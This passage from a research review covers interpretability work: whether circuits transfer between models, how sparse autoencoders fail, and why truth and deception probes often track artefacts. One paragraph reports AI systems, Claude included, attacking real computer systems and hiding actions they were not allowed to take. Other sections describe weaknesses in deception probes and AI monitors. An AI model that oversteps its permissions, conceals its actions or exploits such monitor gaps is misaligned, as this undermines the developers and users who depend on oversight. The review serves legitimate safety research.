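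The number and position of copying heads vary a lot between models. OLMo relies on two very specialised heads, while Pythia 1B spreads copying over at least six. Xu also trained a 51-million-parameter model six times on children's stories containing a code word that the model had to recall later. The retrieval heads were in the first layer in one of the trained models and mainly in the last three layers in the others. In Trott's terms, copying heads generalise by function but not by position.

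### When a simplified explanation leaves familiar text

Researchers can know that a head copies without having an accurate account of how it does so. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues gave an early warning about this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2024, first released in 2023). To explain a network, researchers often simplify it, for example by keeping only the few dimensions in which its activations vary most. If the simplified version makes the same predictions as the original, they take it as a guide to how the original works. Friedman and colleagues checked whether the predictions still matched on unfamiliar inputs.

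Their first networks learned to close brackets in the right order. After "( [ ]", for example, the next closing bracket has to be ")". There were 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. The first layer appeared to work out how deep each position was, and the second to look back to the most recent bracket at the right depth. The researchers then simplified the network by keeping only four dimensions of the vectors that determine where the second layer looks. On familiar bracket patterns, the simplified version agreed with the original almost 100% of the time. On new patterns the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified version often gave different answers, so an interpretation based on it would have underestimated how well the original generalised.

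A different simplification erred in the other direction. Friedman and colleagues restricted the second layer's attention to the single bracket it weighted most heavily. The simplified network matched the original except on brackets nested more deeply than in training, where it did slightly better. Both simplifications had seemed accurate on cases like those in training.

They repeated the test with small models trained to predict the next character in Java functions. The simplified models were less faithful to the originals on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, especially for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the function. The worst case came from simplifying a single head that behaved like an induction head, which reduced agreement with the original model to 75% on repeated words in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. Copying in unfamiliar text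 apparently depends on detail that the main dimensions leave out.

The researchers compare this to early work on the retina, which used bars and grids as stimuli. Some retinal cells respond only when an object moves differently from its background, so experiments with simple stimuli could not have revealed what those cells do.

### One puzzle, three solutions

The best-known sentence-template puzzle gives a model text such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" and checks whether it continues with "Mary". Researchers first described a circuit for this in GPT-2 small, with several types of attention head. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, looked for the same types in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. They include previous-token heads, name-mover heads, which attend from the end of the sentence to "Mary", and subject-inhibition heads, which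 attend to "John", the name the model has to avoid. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when Xu removed each type.

| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Name-mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Subject-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |

Each model depends on a different type of head, and the heads that are almost indispensable in Pythia reduce performance in the other two models. Pythia's name-mover heads attend to the right name, yet the model does better without them, so a head's attention pattern is weak evidence of what it contributes. These heads still have some effect, because when Xu removed them along with the subject-inhibition heads, accuracy fell to 37.6% and "John" became more likely than "Mary". This suggests that Pythia has a second route to the answer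 in its late layers. In OLMoE, the subject-inhibition heads barely affect accuracy but account for most of the margin by which "Mary" beats "John", which a test of accuracy alone would miss.

Random comparisons also mattered for OLMo's subject-inhibition heads. The first random removal happened to improve accuracy, which made the effect of removing the subject-inhibition heads look infinitely larger. Over ten random removals, it was 4.8 times the average random effect.

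Xu did the same for three more tasks: completing a span of years with a later year, continuing a sequence such as the days of the week, and recalling which person lives in which city. No two of the 12 combinations of task and model had both the same type of head as the main cause and an effect of similar size. The closest to a common pattern was in OLMoE, where previous-token heads mattered most in three of the four tasks. Xu proposes that other models with switchable subnetworks will share this pattern, but one such model is not enough to show this.

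There was only one copy of each model, and the three differ in training data and design, so some of the differences may be due to chance in training. Results are more consistent within a single family. Previous work on Pythia models found that the same types of component tend to recur at different sizes. A circuit found in a small Pythia model may therefore be a reasonable guide to a larger Pythia model but a poor guide to another developer's model of the same size.

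### One task, several circuits

Even within one model, a circuit found with one template may not work for another version of the same task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this in GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the latter two being the versions trained to follow instructions. They scored each circuit by its *faithfulness*:

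$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the right answer's score minus a wrong answer's score. $G$ is the whole model, $C$ is the model with only the circuit working normally, and $\varnothing$ is the model with none of it working normally. If $m$ is 4 for $G$, 3 for $C$ and 0 for $\varnothing$, the faithfulness is 0.75.

The researchers first deliberately combined two unrelated tasks. In Llama, a circuit for addition scored −0.17 on a task about which object is in which box, and the circuit for boxes scored 0.12 on addition, so the two tasks use different mechanisms. When the researchers ran the search on an even mixture of the two tasks, it returned one circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as well as the separate circuits had done on their own tasks. About 28% of its connections were in both separate circuits, 15% only in the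 addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit, and 2% in neither. A circuit can therefore score highly without being a single mechanism.

They then wrote 32 variants of four familiar tasks, changing the grammar, complexity or subject matter but not the task itself. For each pair of comparable variants in each model, 136 pairs in total, they tested whether the circuit for one variant also explained the model's behaviour on the other.

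| Task | Works both ways | Works one way | Works neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary-and-John sentences | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Copying a sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transferred in both directions. This total mostly reflects the boxes task, which supplies 101 of the 136 pairs, but even in the other tasks only 15 of 35 pairs transferred both ways. Most of the pairs that failed transferred in one direction only. Rai and colleagues suggest that in these cases one variant's mechanism may include the other's, or the two may overlap only partly. In Qwen, the circuit for questions about the first object in the list scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. A researcher who used only questions about the first object would have had a good explanation of only a small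 part of the task.

Copying is again the exception, with all nine pairs transferring both ways. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied copying in more detail and reached a conclusion that at first seems to contradict Rai and colleagues. They searched repeatedly for the circuits that five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, use to copy sequences of common, less common or rare tokens. The 75 circuits they found differed in structure, and those for rare tokens were consistently larger, so a researcher comparing diagrams would probably have concluded that models copy rare and common tokens differently.

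They found no reliable evidence for that. Connections that appeared only in the circuit for one band of frequencies also helped in the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands made no important difference. Repeated searches on tokens from the same band also gave different circuits, which suggests the search picks one of many nearly equivalent sets of connections each time. A smaller test on subject–verb agreement (as in "the dogs bark") showed the same pattern.

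This negative result would mean little if the tests couldn't detect a real difference, so the researchers checked them on small transformers trained on a synthetic task with two rules. One rule required copying from the prompt and the other required a memorised answer. In six of the models, removing components directly confirmed that the two rules relied on different parts, and the circuit search then detected the difference. Testing a method this way is a more modest use of a synthetic task than predicting what a large model does. The main experiment could still have missed very small differences, and it didn't look at individual token positions or at features inside a component.

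The two studies are compatible, because Bayat Makou and colleagues changed only which tokens the models copied, while Rai and colleagues changed the form of the question. In both, comparing the structure of circuits was a poor test of whether they transfer. In Rai and colleagues' data, circuits that transferred one way typically shared 55% of their connections, and circuits that transferred both ways shared 54%. A better test is to run each circuit on the other condition, but the result depends on which connections are kept. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each component in a circuit, including those the search rejected. In the Pythia models, this raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

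### Circuits that belong to no task in particular

We may learn little about a task from a circuit that passes all of these tests if the model uses the same parts for everything. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, examined this in five open models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, using six tasks, including addition, the Mary-and-John sentences and school science questions. They built circuits from whole components (attention heads and blocks of neurons) and, separately, from individual neurons.

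In the component circuits, typically about 80% to 90% of the parts that mattered for one example also belonged to the circuit for the whole task. But removing another task's circuit reduced accuracy almost as much as removing the task's own. The difference was 0.7 percentage points with one common search method and 5.4 with another. This was mostly because large blocks of neurons appeared in the circuits for nearly every task. If a researcher removes a "circuit for addition" and addition fails, that is weak evidence of an addition circuit unless somebody has also checked whether the model gets worse at other tasks, such as answering science questions.

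The neuron circuits had the opposite weakness. Removing a task's own neurons hurt that task far more than removing another task's neurons, but the circuit for a whole task typically contained only about 4% of the neurons that mattered for a given example. For addition, the heuristics account predicts roughly this, because 36 + 59 and 12 + 7 fit different patterns and should rely on different neurons.

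The choice of search method also had a surprisingly large effect. When Li and Subramani applied the two methods to the same task in the same model, the resulting component circuits shared only 23% of their combined parts. With the first method alone, circuits for two different tasks shared 56%.

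## Sparse autoencoders tested where the true features are known

Attention heads and neurons are part of the model itself, but researchers produce the latents of a sparse autoencoder by training a second network, and that training can go wrong. Researchers have studied how it fails by using generated activations whose true features are known. Several failures that they found or explained this way also occur in language models. But the generated features don't represent human concepts, so these tests can't show whether a latent matches one.

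### What the training objective rewards

An autoencoder turns an activation $a$ into a list of latent strengths $f$, then uses them to build a copy of the activation, $\hat a$:

$$f = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each latent has a row in $W_{\text{enc}}$, which determines when it is active, and a column in $W_{\text{dec}}$, which is the direction it adds when it is. The two can differ, and much of what follows depends on that. The $b$'s are biases, and $\sigma$ is ReLU or a variant that sets most of the strengths to zero. Training minimises

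$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert a - \hat a\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\mathcal{S} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

The first term is the error in the copy, and $\mathcal{S}$ is a penalty on active latents. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$, which some designs leave out, brings latents that are never active back into use. The weights $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ set how much the last two terms count. The designs in this section differ mainly in how they limit latent activity.

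| Design | How it limits activity |
|---|---|
| Standard | Penalises the sum of the latents' strengths |
| TopK | Keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents for each activation |
| BatchTopK | Keeps the strongest latents across a batch, so the number varies between activations |
| JumpReLU | Sets a latent to zero unless it passes a threshold learned for that latent |
| Matryoshka | Limits activity like BatchTopK, but must also rebuild the activation from its first 128 latents alone, its first 512, and so on |
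| Matching Pursuit | Picks latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before picking the next |

Suppose a model has an "animal" feature with direction (1, 0) and a "dog" feature with direction (0, 1). Every dog is an animal, so a passage about a dog has the activation (1, 1), one about a cat has (1, 0), and one about a boat has (0, 0). A quarter of the passages are about animals, and a fifth of those are about dogs. The obvious solution for a sparse autoencoder has an "animal" latent active on all animals and a "dog" latent active on dogs.

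In a second solution, the "animal" latent has encoder (1, −1), so its value is 1 on cats but 1 − 1 = 0 on dogs. The "dog" latent is active on the same passages as before but now adds the direction (1, 1), which includes the missing "animal" part. Both solutions reconstruct every activation perfectly.

| Passage | Share of passages | First solution: animal, dog | Second solution: animal, dog |
|---|---|---|---|
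| Cat or other animal | 20% | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Dog | 5% | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Boat | 75% | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Average penalty | | 0.30 | 0.25 |

The second solution is cheaper because it uses one latent for a dog instead of two, so training favours an "animal" latent that stays silent on dogs. This is the feature absorption that Chanin and colleagues found in the latent for "short". They prove that if $\delta$ measures the degree of absorption, from 0 for none to 1 for full, the average penalty for the pair is

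$$p_{\text{dog}}\,(2-\delta) + p_{\text{other}}$$

where $p_{\text{dog}}$ is the share of passages about dogs and $p_{\text{other}}$ the share about other animals. The penalty falls steadily as absorption increases, while the error stays at zero. Their proof lets the "dog" direction grow longer. If all directions must have length one, the "dog" latent has to read 1.41 on dogs to compensate, which makes the average penalty 0.27 and still favours absorption.

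They also trained an autoencoder with four latents on activations built from four known features. When the features were independent, it recovered all four. When one feature could appear only alongside another, the autoencoder absorbed the broader feature into the narrower one and recovered the other two correctly. The effect was less clear-cut under more realistic conditions. When the strength of the broader feature varied, its latent was only weakly active where it should have been fully active, and it switched off once the feature was weak enough. Some absorption remained even when the narrower feature appeared without the broader one 5% of the time, as "dog" does in "hot dog".

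### Absorption in language models

The proof concerns the autoencoder's objective, so it should apply to any model whose features form hierarchies. Absorption is an unusually good candidate for generalising from toy models to real ones because researchers know what causes it.

Testing this in a language model requires a property with a known right answer, so Chanin and colleagues used the first letter of a token. They studied Gemma 2 2B with Gemma Scope, a large set of autoencoders released by Google DeepMind, and trained a linear probe for each letter for comparison.

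They scored latents on *precision* (how often the feature is present when the latent is active), *recall* (how often the latent is active when the feature is present) and F1, which combines the two and reaches 1 only if both are perfect. The "animal" latent that ignores dogs has a precision of 100% and a recall of 80%, so its F1 is 0.89. In one autoencoder, the main latent for words that start with S scored 0.81. It did not activate on "short", although the probe classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. The latent for the word "short" carried the first-letter information instead. Its direction overlapped with the probe's only about a fifth as much as the main latent's did, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. When the researchers removed the part of its direction that it shared with the probe, ablating the latent no longer had much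 effect on the spelling answer, which is strong evidence that the shared part carried the information about the letter.

Absorption occurred in every autoencoder tested, including hundreds for Gemma and others trained for the study on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. It was more common in autoencoders with more latents and in those with fewer active at a time, so adding latents does not solve the problem. The study's count is probably too low, because it includes a case only if one other latent clearly accounts for the missing letter. The count also stops at layer 17 of 26. By then the model has moved the information about the letter to a later token, so ablating latents on the original word has little effect.

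These results cover spelling rather than meaning. The same test is much harder to run on concepts such as "animal" and "dog", because nobody has an agreed list of the passages on which a model's "animal" feature should be active. The proof still gives good reason to expect absorption with these concepts, if the model has both features and uses them as a hierarchy.

### Thousands of known features

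*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested whether four autoencoder designs could recover 3,200 known features. When every feature was equally common, three designs recovered almost none of them. The fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9%, so the task was solvable and the other three failed because of their designs. When the features had widely varying frequencies, as in practice, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7% to 9%, almost entirely the most common ones. All four still accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. If language models are similar, an autoencoder is most likely to miss the rare features, and its reconstruction score won't reveal that.

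SynthSAEBench adds more of the complications of language. Its generator, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built to give 16,384 features known directions in 768 dimensions, makes each activation in these steps:

1. It draws the features that are present. The most common feature has a 40% chance and the rarest 0.05%, and some features tend to appear together.
2. It applies a hierarchy to 10,880 of the features, arranged in 128 family trees. A feature can't appear without its parent, and no two children of the same parent appear together, just as an animal can't be both a dog and a bird.
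3. It gives each remaining feature a strength, which depends partly on the strength of its parent.
4. It multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results, along with a fixed bias.

An activation contains 34 features on average. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five of the designs on 200 million activations each, with 4,096 latents, and repeated each run with five random seeds. They report that five patterns known from autoencoders for language models also appeared in the generated data:

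- Matryoshka autoencoders had the best latents but rebuilt the activations poorly.
- Matching Pursuit autoencoders rebuilt the activations best but had poor latents.
- Latents were worse than ordinary probes at detecting features.
- Letting more latents be active raised recall and lowered precision.
- BatchTopK and JumpReLU performed almost identically.

No design recovered everything. The best average F1, from the Matryoshka design, was about 0.88.

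When the researchers used the generator to pack the same features into fewer dimensions, so that their directions overlapped more, most designs rebuilt the activations less accurately. Matching Pursuit rebuilt them more accurately, but its latents matched the true features less and less. It was apparently using accidental overlaps between directions to reduce its error. The researchers could not have established this on a language model, because they would not know its true features or be able to adjust how much they overlap.

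### How far the lower-bound argument goes

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso offer SynthSAEBench as a lower bound because a design that fails there is unlikely to work on a language model. The benchmark shows that autoencoders would have problems even if language models stored features exactly as directions, though people often explain autoencoders' failures on language models by saying that the models don't quite do this.

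The argument works only if the generated data is no harder than real activations in any other way, and nobody knows whether it is. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they had to guess the number of features, the strength of the correlations and the shape of the hierarchy. They set the overlap between directions at about the level they would expect if a model the size of Gemma 2 2B had a billion features. If such a model has far fewer, directions overlap more in the benchmark than in the model, and a design could fail on the benchmark but work on the model.

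The number of latents is open to the same objection, because 16,384 features can't each have their own latent when there are only 4,096. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that autoencoders for language models always have too few latents as well. That seems a fair assumption for large models. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) recount in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* that Anthropic's largest autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million latents, and that its researchers thought a complete set would be orders of magnitude larger.

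The strongest support for SynthSAEBench is that it reproduces the five patterns. Researchers already knew these patterns from language models, so they were not predictions. But Matryoshka also remained best on latents, and Matching Pursuit best on reconstruction, when the correlations, frequencies and depth of the hierarchy changed, so these results don't seem to depend on one particular setting. A design that does badly on SynthSAEBench will therefore probably do badly on a language model too.

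Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck is in the autoencoders and not in the linear representation hypothesis. Their results show that the autoencoders' flaws are enough to cause the known failures, but not that they are the only cause in a language model, which may also contain features, like the circle of weekdays, that no single direction captures. In Bolik and colleagues' experiment with yellow shovels, for instance, interference inside the autoencoder explained some of the lost latents but not all.

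Doing well on the benchmark would prove little about natural concepts. The generated data does not represent real things such as dogs, so even a perfect score would not show whether a language model has a direction that matches what people mean by "dog".

### Checking the benchmarks themselves

Most researchers compare autoencoders on language models using SAEBench, a standard set of tests. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), David Chanin checked six of these tests in three ways. He repeated each test on the same autoencoder with new random seeds, tracked its scores during the training of autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B, and compared its scores with the true quality of autoencoders trained on SynthSAEBench. Two of the six tests did badly in all three checks.

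*Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased probe. If every doctor in the training examples is a man, a probe for doctors will partly detect men. Researchers remove the latents most associated with gender and measure how much of the bias disappears. *Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) uses a set of related probes, such as one for each profession. Researchers remove the latents that matter most to one probe and measure how much more its accuracy drops than that of the others. In both tests, researchers choose how many latents to remove, usually 10.

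Chanin built versions of these tests from the generated features and ran them on 35 autoencoders of five designs. He measured true quality by pairing each latent with a known direction and averaging how closely the pairs aligned. The table gives the rank correlation between each test's score and that measure, where +1 means the two rankings match and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Sparse probing, the third test, measures how well a probe trained on only a few latents detects a property.

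| Test | Fewest latents | More latents | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (1, 4, 16) | +0.55 | +0.65 | +0.82 |
| TPP (10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
| TPP on features the autoencoder is too small to track | +0.42 | +0.75 | +0.71 |
| SCR (10, 100, 500) | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

With 500 latents removed, SCR gave higher scores to worse autoencoders. At the usual setting, its correlation with true quality looks respectable in the table, but it ranked an artificial "perfect" autoencoder, which Chanin built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. In other versions of the generator, the correlation at that setting ranged from +0.90 to −0.10. TPP had no correlation with true quality at its usual setting. It correlated better on features that the autoencoders weren't tracking, where the correlation should have been about zero.

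Both scores also did badly on Gemma, which suggests that unrealistic generated data do not fully explain these failures. With 500 latents removed, both scores fell as the autoencoders trained, so an untrained autoencoder would seem better than a trained one. TPP was also very noisy. When Chanin removed 50 latents and repeated the test on the same autoencoder, the TPP scores varied by 23% of their average.

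Sparse probing was the most trustworthy of the three tests, but it could miss differences between autoencoders. When it targeted single features that the autoencoders had room to track, nearly all the autoencoders scored above 99% with 16 latents, although their alignment with the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A version that uses 113 datasets instead of five was the most reliable test in the audit, but it still struggled to separate variants of the same design.

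Chanin could not check two of the six tests, automated interpretation and RAVEL, against known features, and these are the two closest to human concepts. In *automated interpretation*, one language model writes a label for a latent and a second uses the label to predict where the latent will be active. This requires meaningful text, which SynthSAEBench does not have. RAVEL tests whether changing latents can alter what a language model predicts about one thing without affecting what it predicts about related things. This requires a working language model, which SynthSAEBench also does not have.

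Both tests gave fairly stable results on repeated runs, with automated interpretation varying by about 0.5%. But stability is only weak evidence that a test is accurate, because a test can give the same wrong answer every time. SynthSAEBench provides known answers for everything except the properties that would make a latent a concept.

### Random networks as a control

When a test's results can't be compared with the truth, another way to check the test is to run it on something that should fail. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this with language models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced the weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread, and trained autoencoders on the activations. In some versions they kept the trained token vectors,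 and in others they randomised those too.

For each autoencoder, the researchers sampled 100 latents and had an open 70-billion-parameter model write a label for each. They then gave the same model passages with certain tokens marked, sometimes the wrong ones, and asked it to judge from the label whether the marks were in the right places. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for random networks overlapped with those for the trained one. A further control that gave each token new random numbers every time it appeared scored close to chance.

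The comparison between the controls suggests why. Even a random network usually gives the word "dog" a similar activation each time it appears, so an autoencoder can learn a latent that is active on "dog", and another model can label it correctly. That label describes the text but gives no evidence of what the network has learned. To distinguish the trained model from the random networks, Heap and colleagues examined how many distinct tokens activate each latent. In the trained model, latents responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the random networks, each latent responded to only one or a few tokens in every layer.

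Heap and colleagues recount that Anthropic researchers had earlier found that automated interpretation scores separated trained from random networks well in one-layer transformers. In Heap and colleagues' own experiments, random networks also scored noticeably lower than trained ones when the models were small, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. A researcher who validated this test only on a small model would therefore have been wrong to expect it to work as well on larger ones.

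*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* left the language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, unchanged and compared ordinary autoencoders with three partly randomised versions. The first had fixed random decoder directions, the second had a fixed random encoder, and in the third, training could move each decoder direction only a limited distance from its random starting point. These versions scored close to fully trained autoencoders on feature labelling (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing the model's predictions (0.73 against 0.72), but somewhat worse on reconstruction (0.79 against 0.85).

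The third baseline is less random than it sounds, so its good results are weaker evidence against sparse autoencoders. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, but they could still reach a similarity of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to the start. In a space with thousands of dimensions, nearly every true feature is almost at right angles to a random direction, so this autoencoder could still learn a lot. The other two baselines could learn much less, because training could not change the directions in one and could change the pattern of activity in the other only through a threshold.

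Neither study shows that latents in trained models are meaningless, and Heap and colleagues accept that some clearly reflect what the model has learned. But their results mean that a well-labelled latent is weak evidence of a learned concept unless a random network would fail to produce one as good. Tests that depend on the model's predictions are harder for a random network to pass, since it has no useful predictions to disrupt. An ablation showing that a "dog" latent helps a model predict "barked" would therefore be much better evidence than the label.

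### Against simpler methods

Researchers who already know which property they want can skip the autoencoder and train a probe directly on the activations. Probes do better than autoencoders in all three settings with a known answer. On the generated data, logistic regression probes for the 4,096 most common features had an average F1 of 0.974, against 0.88 for the best autoencoder. On first letters, none of the Gemma Scope autoencoders matched the linear probes. For properties of natural text, Chanin's audit summarises work by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), who found that probes built on a few latents did worse than plain logistic regression. That remained true when labelled examples were scarce, some labels were wrong, or the test data differed from the training data, which are conditions where clean features might be expected to help most.

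The audit also cites Wu and colleagues, who found that steering with latents worked less well than prompting the model or adding the difference between two average activations. It cites a Google DeepMind team that reported similarly poor results for autoencoders on a safety-related probing task.

Autoencoders lost to probes on both natural text and generated data. On natural text, the cause might have been that the labels didn't match the model's own features, or that those features weren't directions. In the generated data, the labels match the features exactly and the features are exactly directions, so at least part of the deficit probably comes from the autoencoders themselves. Absorption is one possible cause.

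Autoencoders still have the advantage of finding properties nobody thought to look for. This advantage is also the hardest to verify, because a researcher who finds an unexpected latent has no labels to check it against.

Anthropic's best-known claims for autoencoders are that they find interpretable features in large models and that researchers can use these features to steer the models. Ronge and colleagues tried to reproduce these results with open autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B. They extracted features and steered the model in basic cases, but steering was fragile and depended on the layer, the strength and the context. They also found it difficult to tell apart latents on similar themes. Because they had no access to Claude's activations, they had to assume that Llama 3.1 8B was a reasonable guide to Claude 3 Sonnet. Their criticism therefore relies on generalising between models of different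 sizes, as do many of the claims that critics object to. Their results show that the method can be unreliable, but not how reliable it was in Claude.

### A change of priorities

Two of the laboratories that did the most to develop sparse autoencoders have since moved away from the larger project those autoencoders served. Lindsey announced Anthropic's change on 3 December 2026. One reason for it is that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce.

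Some of the team's new work is investigative, because Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take, and developers want to know what the models were representing when they did so. Lindsey's worry that models write down less of their reasoning also applies beyond Claude, since OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Both problems require researchers to read particular activations correctly, which they can do without a complete list of a model's features.

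Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith, Neel Nanda and others (December 2025), describes a move from ambitious reverse engineering towards solving specific safety problems and measuring progress by experiment. Earlier that year, the team had published its negative results on autoencoders, announcing in the report's title that it was giving autoencoder research a lower priority.

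Lindsey reports that Anthropic already runs monitors based on its tools for translating activations into text, though they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence. SynthSAEBench can't test these tools or automated interpretation, because its activations have no meaning that could be put into words. To test such tools against a known answer, researchers have to plant the answer in a working language model, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did when they tried their tool on a deliberately misaligned model.

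## Probes for truth and deception trained on made-up examples

A probe usually works better than a sparse autoencoder when researchers know which property they want and have labelled examples of it. Labelled examples of truth and deception are hard to get. Both concepts apply to ordinary remarks, but nobody has a large collection of lies that language models told without being asked to. Researchers therefore train probes on sentences they wrote themselves, or on models they instructed to lie. These probes often track some other feature that was introduced when the examples were made, instead of truth or deception.

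### A lie detector from pairs of prompts

The best-known recipe comes from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe its steps:

1. Take a true statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth."
2. Insert it as the model's reply twice, once after the instruction "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", and once with "deceptive" in place of "honest".
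3. Record the activations at one layer for every token of the reply except the last five. At "The blue whale is the", the model has not yet reached the word that makes the statement true or false.
4. Fit a logistic regression that separates the activations under the two instructions.

To score a new reply of $n$ tokens, the probe averages over them:

$$s = b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w\cdot h_j$$

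where $h_j$ is the activation at token $j$, and $w$ and $b$ are the fitted direction and constant. The threshold comes from harmless text. When *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduced the recipe with Llama 3.3 70B, it used 1,000 samples from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers. Researchers usually accept false alarms on 1% of such replies, which would be 10 of the 1,000.

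The choice of threshold can change a probe's results a great deal. Apollo reported that its probe caught at least 96% of lies in a role-play test with 1% false alarms. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that Apollo's released code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens, although the probe judges a whole reply by its average score. With the threshold set from whole replies, the probe caught 73.2%.

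Many studies therefore report the *AUROC*, a measure that needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest reply. It is 0.5 for guesswork and 1 for a perfect ranking, and falls below 0.5 if the probe tends to rank honest replies above lies. A probe can have a high AUROC and still miss most lies at the threshold it would use in practice.

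### What the blue whale pair teaches

Both halves of the pair contain the same true statement about the whale, so neither contains a lie. Only the instruction differs. A probe could separate the halves perfectly by detecting either an intention to deceive or the word "deceptive" in the prompt, and we couldn't tell which from the training data. The two-animal world had the same problem, because nothing in it could distinguish "dog" from "not cat".

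Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested whether deception probes detect false answers or the instruction to give them. Gemma 3 models told to answer factual questions falsely gave the correct answer anyway in 29–41% of cases. The probes scored these correct answers as deceptive about as reliably as the lies. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the AUROC was 0.998 for the correct answers and 1.000 for the lies. The probes were therefore detecting the instruction, or some state it produces, rather than whether the answer was false. Kumar points out that this state could still be an intention to deceive that the model failed to carry out.

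Researchers can avoid the instruction by comparing a true statement with a false one, such as "The blue whale is the smallest mammal on Earth". But the false statement is also a much less likely sentence, so a probe trained on such pairs may learn to detect improbable sentences rather than false ones.

### Truth directions and the word "not"

The early work on truth used pairs of this second kind. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell showed that classifiers trained on a model's activations could tell true statements from false ones. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) used simple sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" and concluded that "at scale" language models represent the truth of such statements linearly. The truth directions it found also worked across different topics and sentence structures. But Levinstein and Herrmann found that Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers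 failed on negated versions of the same statements.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, explain much of this failure. The explanation is easiest to see with a little algebra. Let $t$ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. Let $m$ be 1 if the city and the country in the statement belong together and −1 if they don't. Suppose that the activation, measured from the average, is

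$$h = t\,g + m\,d$$

where $g$ is a direction for truth and $d$ is a direction for "these two go together". In plain statements, $t$ and $m$ are always equal, so a probe learns the sum $g + d$. In negated statements they are always opposite. "The city of Paris is not in Australia" is true, but Paris and Australia don't go together. The activation is then $t(g - d)$, and the probe's score is

$$t\,(g-d)\cdot(g+d) = t\,\big(\lVert g\rVert^2 - \lVert d\rVert^2\big)$$

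The probe therefore works on negated statements if the truth direction is the longer one, and gets them backwards if it is the shorter.

Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on plain statements failed on negated ones in some layers of Llama 3.1 8B and worked in others. At layer 7 of 32, the direction that reverses with negation accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, while the direction that doesn't reverse accounted for about 10%. In layers 4 to 10, the probes classified plain statements almost perfectly but got almost every negated one wrong. The two shares were about equal at layer 12. In the middle layers, the direction that doesn't reverse accounted for the larger share, and the probes worked on both kinds of statement.

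*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) had already questioned Levinstein and Herrmann's conclusion and suggested that success on negation depends more on the language model than on the probe. Poulis and colleagues found that it also depends on the layer. Models may therefore still have a general representation of truth, but the early failure shows that near-perfect accuracy on the training sentences was not enough to distinguish a truth direction from a matching direction.

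Poulis and colleagues found that, even in the better layers, probes carried over less well to statements that take several steps to check, such as "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13" or a claim that exactly two cities in a list of five are in Germany. The truth of these statements became readable only in later layers. All four models in the study had 9 billion parameters or fewer, so larger models may handle more steps.

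### When the truthful answer breaks the rules

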